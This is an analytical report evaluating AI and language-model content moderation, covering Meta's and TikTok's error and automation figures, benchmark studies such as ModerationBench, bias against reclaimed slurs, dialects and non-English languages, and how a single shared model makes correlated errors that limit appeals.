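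Meta's November statement attributed the two figures to "the latest tests" but didn't name the model. Meta had given the same figures to the Financial Times in June, when Ekonomichna Pravda described them as the result of preliminary tests since March. Between June and November, staff were supposed to be moving from Gemini to Muse Spark. The new model may have scored exactly the same on both measures, or Meta may have repeated an old result.

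A model can make fewer mistakes than human reviewers on average but more for some groups of users. Suppose reviewers get 10% of cases wrong in every language, while a model gets 7.5% wrong in the languages that account for four-fifths of cases and 13.5% wrong in the rest. The model's average error rate is 8.7%, so it makes 13% fewer mistakes overall, but users of the second group of languages would face 35% more.

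These figures are hypothetical, but Meta's results suggest that the improvement varies widely by content area. In March it reported over 60% fewer mistakes on adult sexual solicitation. If the 13% average includes that area, the models must have improved on people by less than 13% on average elsewhere, and in some areas they may have done worse than people. Infobae points out that Meta has not described how it ran the tests or which languages they covered, and that nobody outside the company has verified the result.

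The comparison also leaves out the option that matters most for human checks, in which a person reviews the model's flags. If the 13% reduction in mistakes is per decision, the total may not fall. A model that makes about 15% more decisions than the people it replaced would make about as many mistakes as they did.

### Meta's mistakes on the live platforms

The strongest evidence in Meta's favour is the precision it reports for its live platforms, which is a better guide than the 13% because it concerns real removals. For the third quarter of 2025, Meta reported precision of more than 90% on Facebook and more than 87% on Instagram. Its *Community Standards Enforcement Report* (2026) gives figures of around 91% and 92% for the end of the first half of 2026. If language models really took over half of the human review requests during this time, wrongful removals did not rise as a share of all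 removals, and on Instagram their share seems to have fallen.

At this scale, 9% is still a lot of posts. In *Meta touts reduction in policy enforcement 'mistakes'*, an article for the conservative outlet The Post Millennial, Nightingale cites Meta's report for the third quarter of 2025, which counted at least 36.5 million wrongful removals on Facebook and 16.2 million on Instagram, or more than 570,000 a day in total. Meta prefers to report mistakes as a share of everything people post, which comes to fewer than one post in a thousand. Both measures are correct, but people whose posts have been removed will probably care more about the number of mistakes.

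The precision figures have three weaknesses as evidence about language models. They pool the decisions of people, old classifiers and new models. They cover most enforcement actions but not all, and they count pieces of content, so they may not include wrongly disabled accounts. The largest categories also dominate them. Meta warns about this in *False Positive Volume* (2025), noting that each quarter it acts on hundreds of millions of pieces of spam on Facebook but on fewer than 10 million posts for violence and incitement. If precision were 92% for 300 million pieces of spam and only 60% for 10 million posts about violence, the overall figure would be 91%, even though four in ten removals in the second category would be wrong. Meta therefore measures precision separately for each type of violation when it estimates the number of mistakes, but its headline figure is still the overall one.

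A platform can also raise its precision by removing only the most obvious violations. Social Media Today, a trade publication, similarly objected in 2025 that a company that removes far less will make fewer mistakes. It noted that Meta's proactive detection of bullying and harassment (detection before a user complains) had dropped by 20%.

Judging this objection requires knowing how many violations stay up. Meta measures this by prevalence, an estimate of how much of what users see breaks a rule. On Facebook, the prevalence of adult nudity and sexual activity fell from 0.10–0.11% at the end of 2025 to 0.07–0.08% in the second quarter of 2026, an improvement Meta credits to language models. Over the same period, the prevalence of violent and graphic content rose by 0.05 percentage points on both platforms, which Meta attributes to world events.

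The drop in nudity is plausible, but it is about the size of an earlier change that Meta attributed to measurement. In late 2025, the measured prevalence of nudity on Instagram rose from 0.06–0.07% to 0.09–0.11%, which Meta said was because new training had changed how reviewers labelled the samples. In March 2026, Meta also said it was starting to use AI to help measure prevalence, and that its next reports would reflect this. If similar models both remove violations and estimate how many remain, violations they can't recognise will be missing from both counts.

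### Counting lost accounts

Outside groups have tried to count what Meta's own figures might miss. Repro Uncensored, an organisation that tracks online censorship, recorded 210 incidents in 2025 and 657 in the first six months of 2026. Arab 48 and others describe both figures as counts of account takedowns on Meta's platforms. If that is right, the organisation recorded about three times as many takedowns in half the time.

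According to Infobae, the 657 incidents come from all platforms, in 44 countries, and 514 of them were on Meta's. The comparable increase is therefore from 210 in 2025 to 514 in half a year, a rate nearly five times as high. "Takedown" is also too narrow a word, at least for 2025, because the Business & Human Rights Resource Centre describes the 210 as removals and severe restrictions that affected groups working on gender, health and justice. The equivalent count for 2024 was 81, so the rise began well before Meta's March announcement.

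It is hard to judge how much of this reflects Meta's behaviour. A group's count depends on who knows about the group and chooses to report, and Repro Uncensored received a lot of press attention at the end of 2025, when more than 50 organisations that offer abortion advice or serve queer communities lost accounts or had them restricted. Cases documented by 7amleh, a Palestinian digital-rights group, fell sharply in June 2026, and the group warned in its *Quarterly Report* (2026) that users' reporting habits might explain the fall. Infobae adds that Repro Uncensored's incidents do not establish that each decision was wrong, or that AI made it.

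The group found a documented reply in only 98 of the 296 cases with a reported appeal, and nobody knows how many of those replies came from a person. Some replies may have gone unreported. In June 2026, the Oversight Board separately recommended clearer explanations when accounts are disabled and more effective appeals, with human review in difficult cases.

The Brazilian cases show why lost accounts can't all be counted as AI mistakes. Instagram restricted or removed accounts that supported President Lula da Silva in the days before the October presidential run-off, which he won. Meta replied that most of the account removals in Brazil complied with court orders or election rules. If so, a model may have made no judgment in those cases, and complaints about them should go to the courts or the legislature. Meta's reply didn't explain the rest. These cases also happened too late to be included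 in the January–June count that news reports print beside them.

### TikTok: more automation, less detail

TikTok publishes a much higher figure than Meta. *TikTok is cutting human moderators in favour of AI* (Elton, 2026) reports that the company removed more than 188 million videos in the second quarter of 2026, more than 97% of them through automated detection. Figures for earlier quarters come from The Daily Star's *TikTok removed over 16 million videos from Bangladesh*, Business Cafe's *TikTok releases Q4 2025 Community Guidelines Enforcement Report* and Khusoko, which all relay TikTok's own reports. The percentages are calculated from the counts.

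| Quarter | Videos removed | Automated share | Reinstated | Reinstated, as share of removals |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Q2 2025 | 189 million | 87% | 7.4 million | 3.9% |
| Q4 2025 | 175.3 million | 87% | 8.4 million | 4.8% |
| Q1 2026 | 184.0 million | 97% | 8.8 million | 4.8% |

The automated share of TikTok's removals rose by ten percentage points between the last quarter of 2025 and the first quarter of 2026. Removals outside the automated category fell by almost three-quarters, from 22.7 million to 6.0 million. In August 2025, the company had announced plans to lay off hundreds of moderators in London. The layoffs, better software and a new way of sorting removals into categories could each have contributed to the change, but the published totals don't show how much each contributed.

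TikTok's 97% figure covers all automation, including keyword filters, classifiers and software that recognises copies of videos the platform has already banned, so it doesn't show what share of decisions language models make. It is also unclear whether software makes the final decision to remove a video. Business Cafe describes the videos as "detected and taken down" by automation, but Khusoko's table lists them only as "detected", and a person could still confirm the removal of a video that software has detected. The reports about Meta identify the technology, but their figure is less precise than TikTok's and covers only one part of the work.

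The 97% counts only removals, so it doesn't show that moderators had just 3% of the work. It omits every video that a moderator watched and left up, and it gives equal weight to a spam clip and a recording of an assault. Lynda Ouazar, who moderated for TikTok for three years, told Elton that moderators protect the public from what gets past the algorithms, and that they see material including terrorism, child sexual exploitation, rape and self-harm. If people mostly handle the videos that software missed, the remaining 3% may include much of the worst material.

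If TikTok was right to restore the videos it reinstated, just under 5% of its removals around the turn of the year were wrong. That is a rough lower limit, since many people never complain when their videos are removed. The share hardly changed when automation jumped, which is mildly reassuring. But with fewer people to review complaints, reinstatements could stay level while mistakes increased, and the published totals can't rule that out.

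### Disputes under EU law

The 43% figure for fully automated decisions comes from the European Commission's database, which records what platforms declare about their decisions but not whether those decisions were right. Appeals Centre Europe's *Transparency Report* (2026) provides some outside evidence on whether they were. Between April 2025 and March 2026, the centre, an out-of-court body to which EU users can take disputes with platforms, disagreed with the platform in 65% of cases about content removed under rules on restricted goods and services, which at Meta, for example, cover drugs and firearms.

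The 65% figure is not an error rate for all removals, because people bring a dispute when they feel strongly that they are right, so the centre sees a heavily selected group. Some of those removals were also presumably human decisions. The figure does show that many wrong removals were still in place when users took them to an outside body. The centre can usually say even less about suspended accounts, because in the vast majority of those cases platforms were "unable or unwilling" to hand over the content that it would need to review the decision.

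## What mistakes do language-model moderators make, and whose speech do they affect?

Bluesky, a social network much like X, makes both its users' posts and its own moderation labels public, so outsiders can compare its decisions with the posts. In *Can Foundation Models Moderate Online Content?*, Majumdar, Paul and colleagues (2026) made this comparison using ModerationBench, a test set of 4,000 posts that can contain both text and images.

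### Language models against Bluesky's own system

The test set has four groups of 1,000 posts. Two of the authors independently judged each post under Bluesky's rules, and a third settled disagreements.

| Group of posts | Unsafe, according to the researchers | Labelled by Bluesky |
|---|---|---|
| Random sample of the platform | 2.7% | 0.6% |
| Posts that Bluesky had labelled | 83.7% | 100% |
| Unlabelled posts most similar to labelled ones | 34.6% | 0% |
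| Posts from verified organisations | 0% | 0% |

Bluesky misses many posts that closely resemble ones it acts on, but the 34.6% is not the share of all violations it misses, because the researchers picked these posts for their resemblance to labelled ones. The researchers also considered about 16% of Bluesky's labelled posts safe. Both software and people make these errors. Software from the company Hive labels sexual, graphic and self-harm content, while human moderators label rude, intolerant and threatening posts.

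The researchers then gave the posts to several language models that can process images. In the instruction-driven setting, the prompt contained up to three parts of the policy: a definition of each label, the principles behind the rules, and detailed rules with exceptions. Models that received only the definitions flagged far more random posts than the researchers did. Adding detail roughly halved the number of flags and raised F1 by up to 25%, probably because the detailed rules contain the exceptions. With the full policy, the results on random posts were as follows:

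| System | Precision | Recall | F1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.5 (Google) | 55% | 67% | 0.60 |
| Gemma 4 (Google, open-weight) | 42% | 67% | 0.52 |
| Qwen 3.5 (Alibaba, open-weight) | 44% | 62% | 0.52 |
| GPT-5.6 (OpenAI) | 31% | 58% | 0.41 |
| Bluesky's own system | 100% | 12% | 0.22 |

Majumdar and colleagues emphasise that the F1 score of the best model, Gemini 3.5, is nearly three times that of Bluesky's system, but this comparison rests on very few unsafe posts. The published scores are consistent with about 24 in the random sample. If that number is right, Gemini 3.5 found 16 of them and wrongly flagged 13 permitted posts, while Bluesky's system found 3 and wrongly flagged none.

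Thirteen wrong flags per 1,000 posts would amount to about 15 million across the 1.14 billion posts the researchers collected over ten months, more than the 11.9 million labels of every kind that Bluesky applied in that time. This estimate is rough because it is based on only 13 wrongly flagged posts. Still, a platform that mainly wants to avoid over-removal could reasonably prefer the system with the lower F1.

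In the example-driven setting, the prompt contained ten past decisions for each label instead of the detailed policy. With typical examples of each label, Gemini 3.5 scored 0.59, almost the same as before, at nearly three times the cost. With examples chosen for their similarity to the new post, the models did much worse because they flagged too many posts as rude or otherwise harmful. This seems to conflict with Mazzoni and Failla's finding that similar precedents can help. A likely explanation is that all the similar examples were posts Bluesky had labelled, while the safe examples came from organisations' accounts, so the prompts never included a borderline post that moderators had left up.

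Llama Guard 4, which Meta trained to check chatbot conversations for unsafe content, flagged 15% of the posts from verified organisations using its own categories. The researchers considered none of these posts unsafe. Llama 4, the general model it came from, flagged 2% of the same posts under Bluesky's policy. A model designed as a safety tool therefore may not moderate ordinary conversation between people well.

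### What has changed since GPT-3.5

Kumar, AbuHashem and Durumeric (2023), in *Watch Your Language*, ran one of the first large tests of language-model moderation. They gave GPT-3.5 the written rules of 95 Reddit communities and, for each community, 500 comments that volunteer moderators had removed and 500 they had left up. In the median community, accuracy was 64%, precision 83% and recall 40%. GPT-3.5 agreed with the moderators 82% of the time in a community about films but only 42% of the time in r/AskHistorians, below the 50% expected from random guessing. Moderators of r/AskHistorians enforce standards of expertise that are hard to judge from a single comment.

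The researchers then tried the model on recent comments, of which moderators removed only about 2%. Precision fell from 83% to 6.2%. The drop mostly reflects the lower removal rate, since both sets of results imply that GPT-3.5 wrongly flagged 8–9% of permitted comments.

Violations were about as rare in ModerationBench's random posts as in the recent Reddit comments, but Gemini 3.5 found 67% of the unsafe posts, compared with 29% for GPT-3.5 on the Reddit comments. Gemini 3.5 also wrongly flagged only around 1.3% of permitted posts. Much of this is probably real progress, but the studies used different platforms and standards. Kumar and colleagues compared GPT-3.5's decisions with what busy volunteers had removed, while Majumdar and colleagues compared models with their own careful labels, so the older model may look worse partly because the volunteers missed violations.

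Newer models haven't solved the problem of missing context. When Kumar and colleagues showed GPT-3.5 the comment that a post was replying to, it corrected 35% of its errors on replies. It corrected 40% of the false positives but only 6% of the missed violations, so the context mostly reduced over-removal. ModerationBench presents every post alone, so even its best scores come from models that couldn't see the conversation.

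### Whose judgment counts as correct?

In all these scores, someone's judgment counts as the right answer. That is reasonable for a threat or a pornographic image, but careful people who have read the same rule disagree about some posts.

Researchers often measure agreement between two people with Cohen's kappa, which is 0 when they agree no more often than by chance and 1 when they always agree. The two main annotators of ModerationBench reached 0.81, which is high. Two authors later reviewed posts that Gemma 4 and Qwen 3.5 had labeled differently, and chose the better label for each. The two authors' kappa was only 0.27. When one model had labeled a post rude and the other safe, they preferred the same label just 40% of the time.

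The high overall agreement comes largely from easy posts. When a post is borderline rude, a model's "error" may be little more than a disagreement with one researcher. Two equally careful teams could label these posts differently and so give the same model different accuracy scores.

Labels also depend on who the annotators are. The survey *Multilingual Hate Speech Detection and Counterspeech Generation* (2026) cites a dataset on which annotators in the United States and India agreed in only 67% of cases. A platform that applies one rule worldwide has to choose whose interpretation to follow, however good its model is.

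Some of the labels used to score moderators are poor. Machlovi, Saleki and colleagues (2025), in *Towards Safer AI Moderation*, merged ten public datasets and sorted their labels into "safe" and "unsafe". The unsafe examples include a tweet about having eaten yellow snow as a child and another reporting that police had fired tear gas at a crowd chanting "peace and harmony". Llama Guard labeled both safe, which counted as two mistakes. SafePhi, a model the researchers trained on the merged data, labeled the tear-gas tweet unsafe, which counted as correct. SafePhi's average F1 was 0.89, against 0.77 for OpenAI's moderation tool and 0.74 for Llama Guard. SafePhi may have scored higher partly because it moderates better and partly because it learned the datasets' labeling patterns, but the scores can't separate the two effects.

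### Reclaimed slurs

A reclaimed slur is an insult that members of the insulted group use among themselves, for example to express friendship or pride. Whether it breaks a hate-speech rule depends on who wrote it and why, which may not be clear from the text.

Chance and Chang tested moderation systems on 300 English posts, 100 for each of three slurs: the n-word, a homophobic slur and a sexist one. At least five members of the relevant community labelled each post, and by majority vote they judged about 59% of the uses to be reclaimed. The audit covered four general models, including GPT-4o and Llama 3, and four systems built for moderation, with Perspective API as an older point of comparison.

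Agreement with the community's majority was poor, with kappa ranging from −0.10 to 0.30 across the three slurs. For the n-word, it was negative for nearly every system. A program that always answered "reclaimed" would have been right 59% of the time. Only GPT-4o and OpenAI's moderation model beat that, and only when the prompt included definitions of reclaimed and derogatory use. WildGuard, a moderation model from the Allen Institute for AI, flagged every reclaimed post as harmful. These errors affect people the rule is supposed to protect, and in this audit they affected Black users' speech the most.

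Policy wording doesn't fully explain the errors. Llama Guard 3's hate rule covers content that "demeans or dehumanizes" people because of characteristics such as race. A friendly use of a slur does neither, so the rule should allow it. Yet Llama Guard often flagged such uses of the n-word and a homophobic slur, and put them in the same hate category as actual attacks. The policy for Google's ShieldGemma is less clear. It explicitly prohibits racial slurs but permits positive references to a protected group, and a reclaimed slur could be both.

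Chance and Chang then tested whether explaining reclaimed use in the prompt would help. Adding a statement that reclaimed language is not a violation raised ShieldGemma's F1 from 0.45 to 0.64. The average probability of a violation fell by 0.13 for reclaimed posts but also by 0.06 for derogatory ones, so the new wording would let some real abuse through. Definitions helped GPT-4o and Gemma 2 but made Llama 3 and WildChat worse. The models' explanations also repeated words from the definitions whatever the verdict, so an explanation that uses the policy's language is weak evidence that the model has applied the policy.

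The community members assumed that the author belonged to the group when they answered. The longer prompt told the models to assume this too, but the basic prompt didn't, so some of the improvement may have come from that information instead of the definitions. Platforms often don't know an author's identity either, so the low scores may be realistic. But they don't show that a model would misunderstand reclaimed language if it were told who was speaking.

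The audit is also small, and its models are a few generations old. Several of the moderation systems return only "safe" or "unsafe", which the researchers had to translate into "reclaimed" or "derogatory". The exact rankings matter less than the general pattern that systems react strongly to the word and much less to how it is used.

### False positives without offensive words

Language-model moderators can wrongly flag comments that contain no slurs or other offensive terms. *Probing Association Biases in LLM Moderation Over-Sensitivity* (Wang, Yu and colleagues, 2025) tested GPT-4o on comments that human annotators had considered harmless. About half of the comments it wrongly called toxic contained no offensive term. Another model, GPT-3.5 Turbo, called the comment "Yes you are." toxic. Still, a harmless comment was about five times as likely to be flagged if it contained an offensive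 term, since such terms appeared in only about 16% of the harmless comments but in roughly half of the false positives.

To find out what else led the models to flag comments, the researchers asked them to imagine who had written each comment and in what situation. They then measured which topics were more prominent in the imagined scene than in the comment. The scenes for wrongly flagged comments leaned more towards politics, debate and conspiracy than those for correctly cleared comments. The differences were much smaller for topics of race and gender, and close to zero for the topic of Black people.

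This is somewhat surprising, because older classifiers are known to treat the mere name of a group as a sign of abuse. The main analysis used only short comments without offensive terms, so it doesn't contradict the audit of reclaimed slurs. It suggests that these models handle neutral mentions of identity groups better than slurs or political arguments.

Imagined scenes are not reliable evidence of why a model reached a verdict, so the researchers also tested the effect of political context directly. They added a short introduction to each of 5,000 harmless comments that placed it in a discussion of politics or of an unspecified topic. The political version raised the share of comments wrongly flagged by 0.3 to 0.9 percentage points, depending on the model. Mentioning Republicans raised it by up to 1.2 points, compared with at most 0.4 for Democrats. These effects are small, but an increase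 of 0.9 points would mean 9,000 more wrong flags per million harmless comments in political discussions. The study tested GPT-4 Turbo, GPT-3.5 Turbo and Llama 3.1, and newer models may behave differently.

### Languages other than English

The best recent evidence on languages comes from Sabadin, Harding and Kingston (2026), in *Harm Is Behavioural, Moderation Is Lexical*. They tested five open systems in eleven languages on short statements that native speakers had written or checked. Some statements were hateful but contained no slur, profanity or explicit insult. Others were harmless but looked like hate, for example because they quoted an insult to reject it. Two of the systems, Qwen3Guard-8B and PolyGuard, are fairly large language models trained to recognise unsafe requests to chatbots:

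| Language | Qwen3Guard-8B: harmless flagged / hate missed | PolyGuard: harmless flagged / hate missed |
|---|---|---|
| English | 26% / 9% | 61% / 1% |
| Spanish | 31% / 9% | 64% / 4% |
| German | 31% / 16% | 65% / 6% |
| Arabic | 29% / 63% | 69% / 16% |
| Hindi in Latin letters | 20% / 77% | 57% / 40% |

Reporting only wrongful flags would be very misleading here. Qwen3Guard-8B's rate of wrongful flags for Hindi speakers is the lowest in the table, but that is because it flags little of anything in romanised Hindi, and it misses more than three-quarters of the hate it should catch. PolyGuard performs badly in both respects for Arabic speakers. It flags more of their harmless statements than in any other language, and it misses more hate than in English or the European languages.

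Larger models don't necessarily close the gap between languages. Sabadin and colleagues measured how often a system ranked a hateful statement above a harmless one, where guessing gives 50%. Across nine languages, the average rose from 65% for a small version of Qwen3Guard to 81% for the 8B version. In Arabic it rose only from 55% to 59%, and in romanised Hindi it stayed at 54%. PolyGuard did no better in either language, although its developers had trained it on both.

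Two of the authors work for Tuteliq, a company that sells safety software, and the tests used these chatbot guards outside their intended purpose. The harmless statements were deliberately tricky, so 26% is not an estimate of how much ordinary English speech such a system would flag.

Other recent studies also found that performance varies by language, but they differ on which error is more common. In *Explain the Flag* (2026), systems built on Claude and Llama wrongly flagged harmless text more often in Greek than in English or French. But a specially trained model in *From Specialization to Generalization* (2026) was nearly perfect on non-hateful text and did poorly on slurs across the languages of the HateCheck tests, the same family of tests that Sabadin and colleagues used. Which error is more common seems to depend on the system as well as the language, so a platform would have to measure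 both errors in each language it serves.

*From Native Memes to Global Moderation* (2026) found that translating hateful memes into English before moderation removed context the models needed and made both large and small models perform worse.

Evidence on dialect is thinner. Sabadin and colleagues cite a 2019 study by Maarten Sap and others, in which models trained on common hate-speech datasets were up to twice as likely to label tweets in African American English offensive. Ghimire (2025), in *How AI Fails*, found that a widely used classifier scored text in this dialect as 1.8 times more toxic on average than text in standard American English. Both results concern older classifiers. *LLMs Silently Correct African American English* (2026) tested language models and found that six of them preferred to continue a passage in standard English even when the passage was in the dialect. This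 preference is a reason to expect trouble in moderation, but it doesn't show that the models would wrongly remove posts. There seems to be no direct test of how current language-model moderators treat dialect.

### Do people and models find the same cases hard?

*Humans and AI Respond Similarly to Task Difficulty* (Davidson, 2026) compared 1,854 American adults with six reasoning models, which write out intermediate steps before they answer. Each participant saw 15 pairs of invented social media posts and chose from each pair the post more likely to break a hate-speech policy based on X's. The models judged the same pairs. Davidson varied the slurs, topics, replies, likes, and the apparent race and gender of the users posting. Davidson measured effort by people's response times and by the length of the models' reasoning.

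When both posts contained the same slur, or neither contained one, people took 31% longer than on other pairs, and the models wrote 51% to 306% more reasoning. The correlation between the time people took and reasoning length was 0.85 to 0.93 when averaged over each combination of slurs, but only 0.15 to 0.19 for individual pairs. Reasoning length is therefore much better for identifying which kinds of cases people find difficult than for predicting which particular pair they will find difficult.

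Models and participants can find the same pairs of posts difficult and still choose differently. On the 20% of pairs where a model reasoned most, it chose the same post as the participant only 51–63% of the time, compared with the 50% expected by chance. On the 20% where it reasoned least, they agreed 75–95% of the time.

Similar answers from people and models also aren't necessarily correct. In the easiest pairs, one post tended to contain a racist or homophobic slur and the other no slur, and both people and models usually chose the post with the worse word. If that word were quoted or reclaimed, they might make the same mistake equally fast. Davidson notes that the task has no correct answer, and only one person judged each pair, so the study can't show how often two people would have agreed. Low agreement between people and models on the hard pairs could reflect errors by the models,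 errors by the participants, or reasonable disagreement.

The results suggest that a platform could send human reviewers the kinds of posts that lead the model to reason at length. This might work better than relying on the model's stated probability, which is almost always near 0 or 1 after it has reasoned. But it would not catch posts that the model misjudges quickly.

In its reasoning summaries, Gemini 2.5 Pro sometimes discussed what a reclaimed anti-Black slur means in African American English and prioritized posts by white users for moderation. This could prevent some over-removal, but the model inferred race from names and profile pictures, so a Black user with an ambiguous name or no photo might not benefit.

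### Human reviewers make many of the same mistakes

Kumar and colleagues examined 244 cases from r/worldnews, a large news community, in which GPT-3.5 had disagreed with the moderators. The researchers sided with the model in 48% of the supposed false positives, where it had flagged comments that moderators left up. One such comment clearly insulted another user, despite the community's ban on personal attacks. The researchers also cite earlier work on Crossmod, an older automated tool. Reddit moderators in that work said they would have removed 95% of the comments that Crossmod had flagged but nobody had taken down. Human moderators evidently miss many violations, so some errors attributed to models are moderators' errors.

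A model's bias can also come from people. According to Sabadin and colleagues, Sap's 2019 study found that annotators were less likely to call a tweet offensive when they knew its likely dialect. A later study found that annotators with more racist beliefs rated African American English as more toxic and anti-Black language as less toxic.

The language tests show that native speakers can still do much better than the models. Sabadin and colleagues compared each system with individual annotators on the same statements, and the system did reliably worse in 51 of 55 combinations of system and language. Native speakers' accuracy, averaged over hateful and harmless statements, was about 86% in Arabic and 92% in romanised Hindi, while the best systems did barely better than guessing.

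Three of the four exceptions were in French. The models matched or beat the annotators there, but the annotators had called 55% of the French statements that the test's writers considered harmless hateful. Because the test scored models against its writers' labels, a French model could lower its score by agreeing with the annotators.

The annotators also had advantages that a platform's reviewers may lack. They knew the language, and they weren't working through a queue of hundreds of posts. Even skilled native speakers can do little for users if the platform employs too few of them. *The Enforcement and Feasibility of Hate Speech Moderation* (2026) simulated a process in which software selects tweets for human review, using the numbers of reviewers that platforms report. In the simulation, English, French and German speakers saw meaningfully less hate speech, but Arabic, Spanish and Portuguese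 remained effectively unmoderated.

Even a skilled reviewer who sees a reclaimed slur without the author's profile or the surrounding conversation has to guess the speaker's purpose, much as the model did. Replacing the model with a person would not prevent wrong guesses unless the platform also showed the person more context.

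## What changes when one model judges everyone?

A language model that misjudges a post will usually misjudge it again, on every forum that gives it the same rule. Such mistakes are called correlated errors, meaning errors that several decisions share because they come from the same model or the same training data. When a tired human moderator wrongly removes a post, the next moderator may well leave a similar one up.

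### Five forums and an appeal

Suppose a user posts the same lawful comment on five forums, each of which wrongly removes such comments 5% of the time. If the forums' errors are independent, the chance that all five remove the comment is 0.05⁵, or about 3 in 10 million. If all five use the same model with the same rule and settings, they all make the same decision, so the chance is 5%.

The shared model doesn't make more mistakes, but it distributes them differently. For a million users who each post one comment on all five forums, the totals would be:

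| | Independent errors | One shared model |
|---|---|---|
| Wrong removals | 250,000 | 250,000 |
| Users who lose the comment on at least one forum | about 226,000 | 50,000 |
| Users who lose it on all five | fewer than 1 | 50,000 |

With the shared model, far fewer users lose anything, but those who do have no other platform to turn to. The overall error rate is 5% in both columns, so a platform that reports only this rate does not reveal the difference.

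Human reviewers' errors are not fully independent, because reviewers find many of the same posts confusing. Suppose one lawful comment in ten is ambiguous, and each forum's reviewers wrongly remove 41% of the ambiguous comments but only 1% of the rest. The overall error rate is still 5%, but the chance that a lawful comment is removed from all five forums rises to about 1 in 860. That is thousands of times higher than if the errors were independent, but still about 43 times lower than if the forums shared one model.

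The same thing can happen on a single platform. Suppose a platform suspends anyone who has three posts removed, and a user writes ten lawful posts. If each post has an independent 5% chance of being wrongly removed, the user has about a 1.2% chance of being suspended. But if the model always misjudges the way 5% of users write, all of those users are suspended. Missed violations are correlated too, so a harasser who finds a wording that one forum's model overlooks can use it on the other four.

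An appeal is useful only if the second decision can differ from the first. If a model wrongly removes 5% of lawful comments and everyone appeals, an independent reviewer with the same error rate would leave only 0.25% of lawful comments down. If the same model reviews the appeals with the same input and gives the same answers, all 5% stay down.

A model's answers to the same request vary somewhat between runs. In *Longitudinal Monitoring of LLM Content Moderation of Social Issues*, Dai, Lurie and colleagues (2025) asked chatbots to repeat Wikipedia articles and recorded their refusals. In 100 runs of each request, GPT-4.1 refused "History of abortion" every time and "Anti-abortion movements" 75 times. Refusing to repeat an article is different from removing a post. But if a moderation model behaved this way, an appeal that only reran the model would restore a post it removed 75% of the time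 in one case out of four, by chance, and would never restore a post it wrongly removed every time. An appeal therefore needs something new, such as the surrounding conversation, a different model or a person.

### The theory of algorithmic monoculture

Kleinberg and Raghavan (2021), in *Algorithmic Monoculture and Social Welfare*, use "algorithmic monoculture" to mean many decision-makers relying on the same algorithm. The term comes from farming, where one disease can destroy a whole region's crop if every field grows the same plant. They show that monoculture can do harm even without such a shock.

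Kleinberg and Raghavan model two firms that each hire one person from the same pool of candidates. Each firm can rank the candidates with its own human evaluator or use a vendor's algorithm, which is more accurate but gives both firms the same ranking. The firms choose in random order, and each hires the highest-ranked candidate still available. Kleinberg and Raghavan prove that, under two conditions, for any level of human accuracy there is a more accurate algorithm that both firms would rationally choose, although the firms would hire better people overall if neither used it.

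The proof starts with an algorithm exactly as accurate as the human evaluators. If both firms use it, the firm that chooses second gets the algorithm's second choice. That firm would do better with an independent ranking if the first condition holds. The condition is that when two independent rankings disagree about the best candidate, the top choice in either one is better on average than the same ranking's second choice.

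As the algorithm improves, it reaches a point where a firm whose competitor uses it would do equally well with the algorithm or its own evaluator. But the competitor now chooses more accurately than a human evaluator would, so it tends to leave worse candidates behind, which is the second condition. Both firms would therefore be better off if neither used the algorithm. If the algorithm is very slightly better still, each firm strictly prefers it, but both remain worse off than if neither used it.

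This result doesn't carry over well to moderation, because two firms can't hire the same candidate but any number of forums can leave up the same post. Without that scarcity, five forums that adopt a more accurate model make fewer mistakes in total. Even for hiring, the loss may be modest. *Price of Anarchy of Algorithmic Monoculture* (2026) derives a tight bound on it and concludes that monoculture in such markets "seems to not pose a grave risk" to overall welfare.

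The hiring firms' incentives resemble those of platforms. Each platform can sensibly choose the model with the lowest cost and error rate, and none has to bear the harm to a user whom they all exclude. Kleinberg and Raghavan mention applicants who are locked out of a whole market, but their theorem is about the quality of the people hired.

Bommasani, Creel and colleagues (2022), in *Picking on the Same Person*, focus on the people being judged. They call it outcome homogenization when the same individuals get bad outcomes from every decision-maker, and they measure it with a ratio:

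H = (share of people whom every decision-maker fails) / (f₁ × f₂ × … × f_k)

Each f is the failure rate of one of the k decision-makers. H is 1 when joint failures are as common as they would be if errors were independent. In the five-forum example with a shared model, H is 0.05 / 0.05⁵, or 160,000.

The researchers expected systems with shared components to fail the same people more often. Sharing training data reliably had this effect on three datasets commonly used to study fairness. Sharing a foundation model, a general model that companies adapt for many tasks, had mixed effects, depending on how the model was adapted. Systems that kept the shared model fixed and trained only a simple final layer failed the same people more often than systems that fine-tuned the whole model. A policy prompt also leaves the model unchanged, so platforms that only write prompts may share more errors than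 platforms that fine-tune. That is a guess, because the experiments used CLIP and RoBERTa, which are much older and smaller than the models platforms use today.

Their measure fits moderation better than the hiring theorem does, but it assumes that everyone deals with every decision-maker. Most people don't post the same thing on five platforms, and losing an account on one very large platform may hurt more than losing accounts on five small ones. Some posts also deserve removal everywhere. Bommasani and colleagues similarly note that every law firm can justifiably reject would-be lawyers who haven't passed the bar exam. For moderation, a "failure" should therefore mean a wrong decision. If every removal counted, five forums that all deleted the same death threat would look like a problem.

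### How often do models disagree?

If models often disagree, a user silenced by one forum's model may find another forum whose model lets them post. Gomez, Machado and colleagues (2024) report in *Algorithmic Arbitrariness in Content Moderation* that about 30% of moderation decisions could change with the random seed, the number that determines a program's random choices during training.

In one study, researchers trained a model that detects toxic text 40 times on the same data. Only the random seed varied, which changed the starting values of the final layer and the order of the training examples. They kept the 35 copies that were about as accurate as a published version. On 34% of test texts, at least two of these copies disagreed. In a similar experiment with 16 copies of a different model, the figure was 24%. The models were classifiers built on RoBERTa, so the study doesn't directly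 measure how language models that follow a written policy behave.

The 34% figure counts a text as contested even if 34 copies agree and one doesn't, so training more copies can only increase it. Any two copies disagreed on 8.3% of texts, about half the 17% expected if a fair coin had decided the contested cases. Gomez and colleagues' comparison of the models to judges who flip coins therefore overstates the disagreement. On a typical contested text, about 86% of the copies gave one answer and 14% the other. The test sets were also deliberately difficult, and ordinary posts would probably cause fewer conflicts. It is more worrying that copies sometimes disagreed about texts on which all the human annotators had agreed.

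The same figures also show how much the copies' errors overlap. On one test set, the published version was wrong about 16.6% of the time, and two copies disagreed on 6.8% of texts. There are only two possible labels, so when two copies disagree, exactly one of them is wrong. If each copy was about as accurate as the published version, both were wrong together on:

(16.6% + 16.6% − 6.8%) / 2 = 13.2% of texts

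When one copy made an error, the other also made it about 80% of the time. If their errors were independent, the overlap would be only about 17%. Five forums that each trained their own copy on the same data would still repeat most of each other's mistakes.

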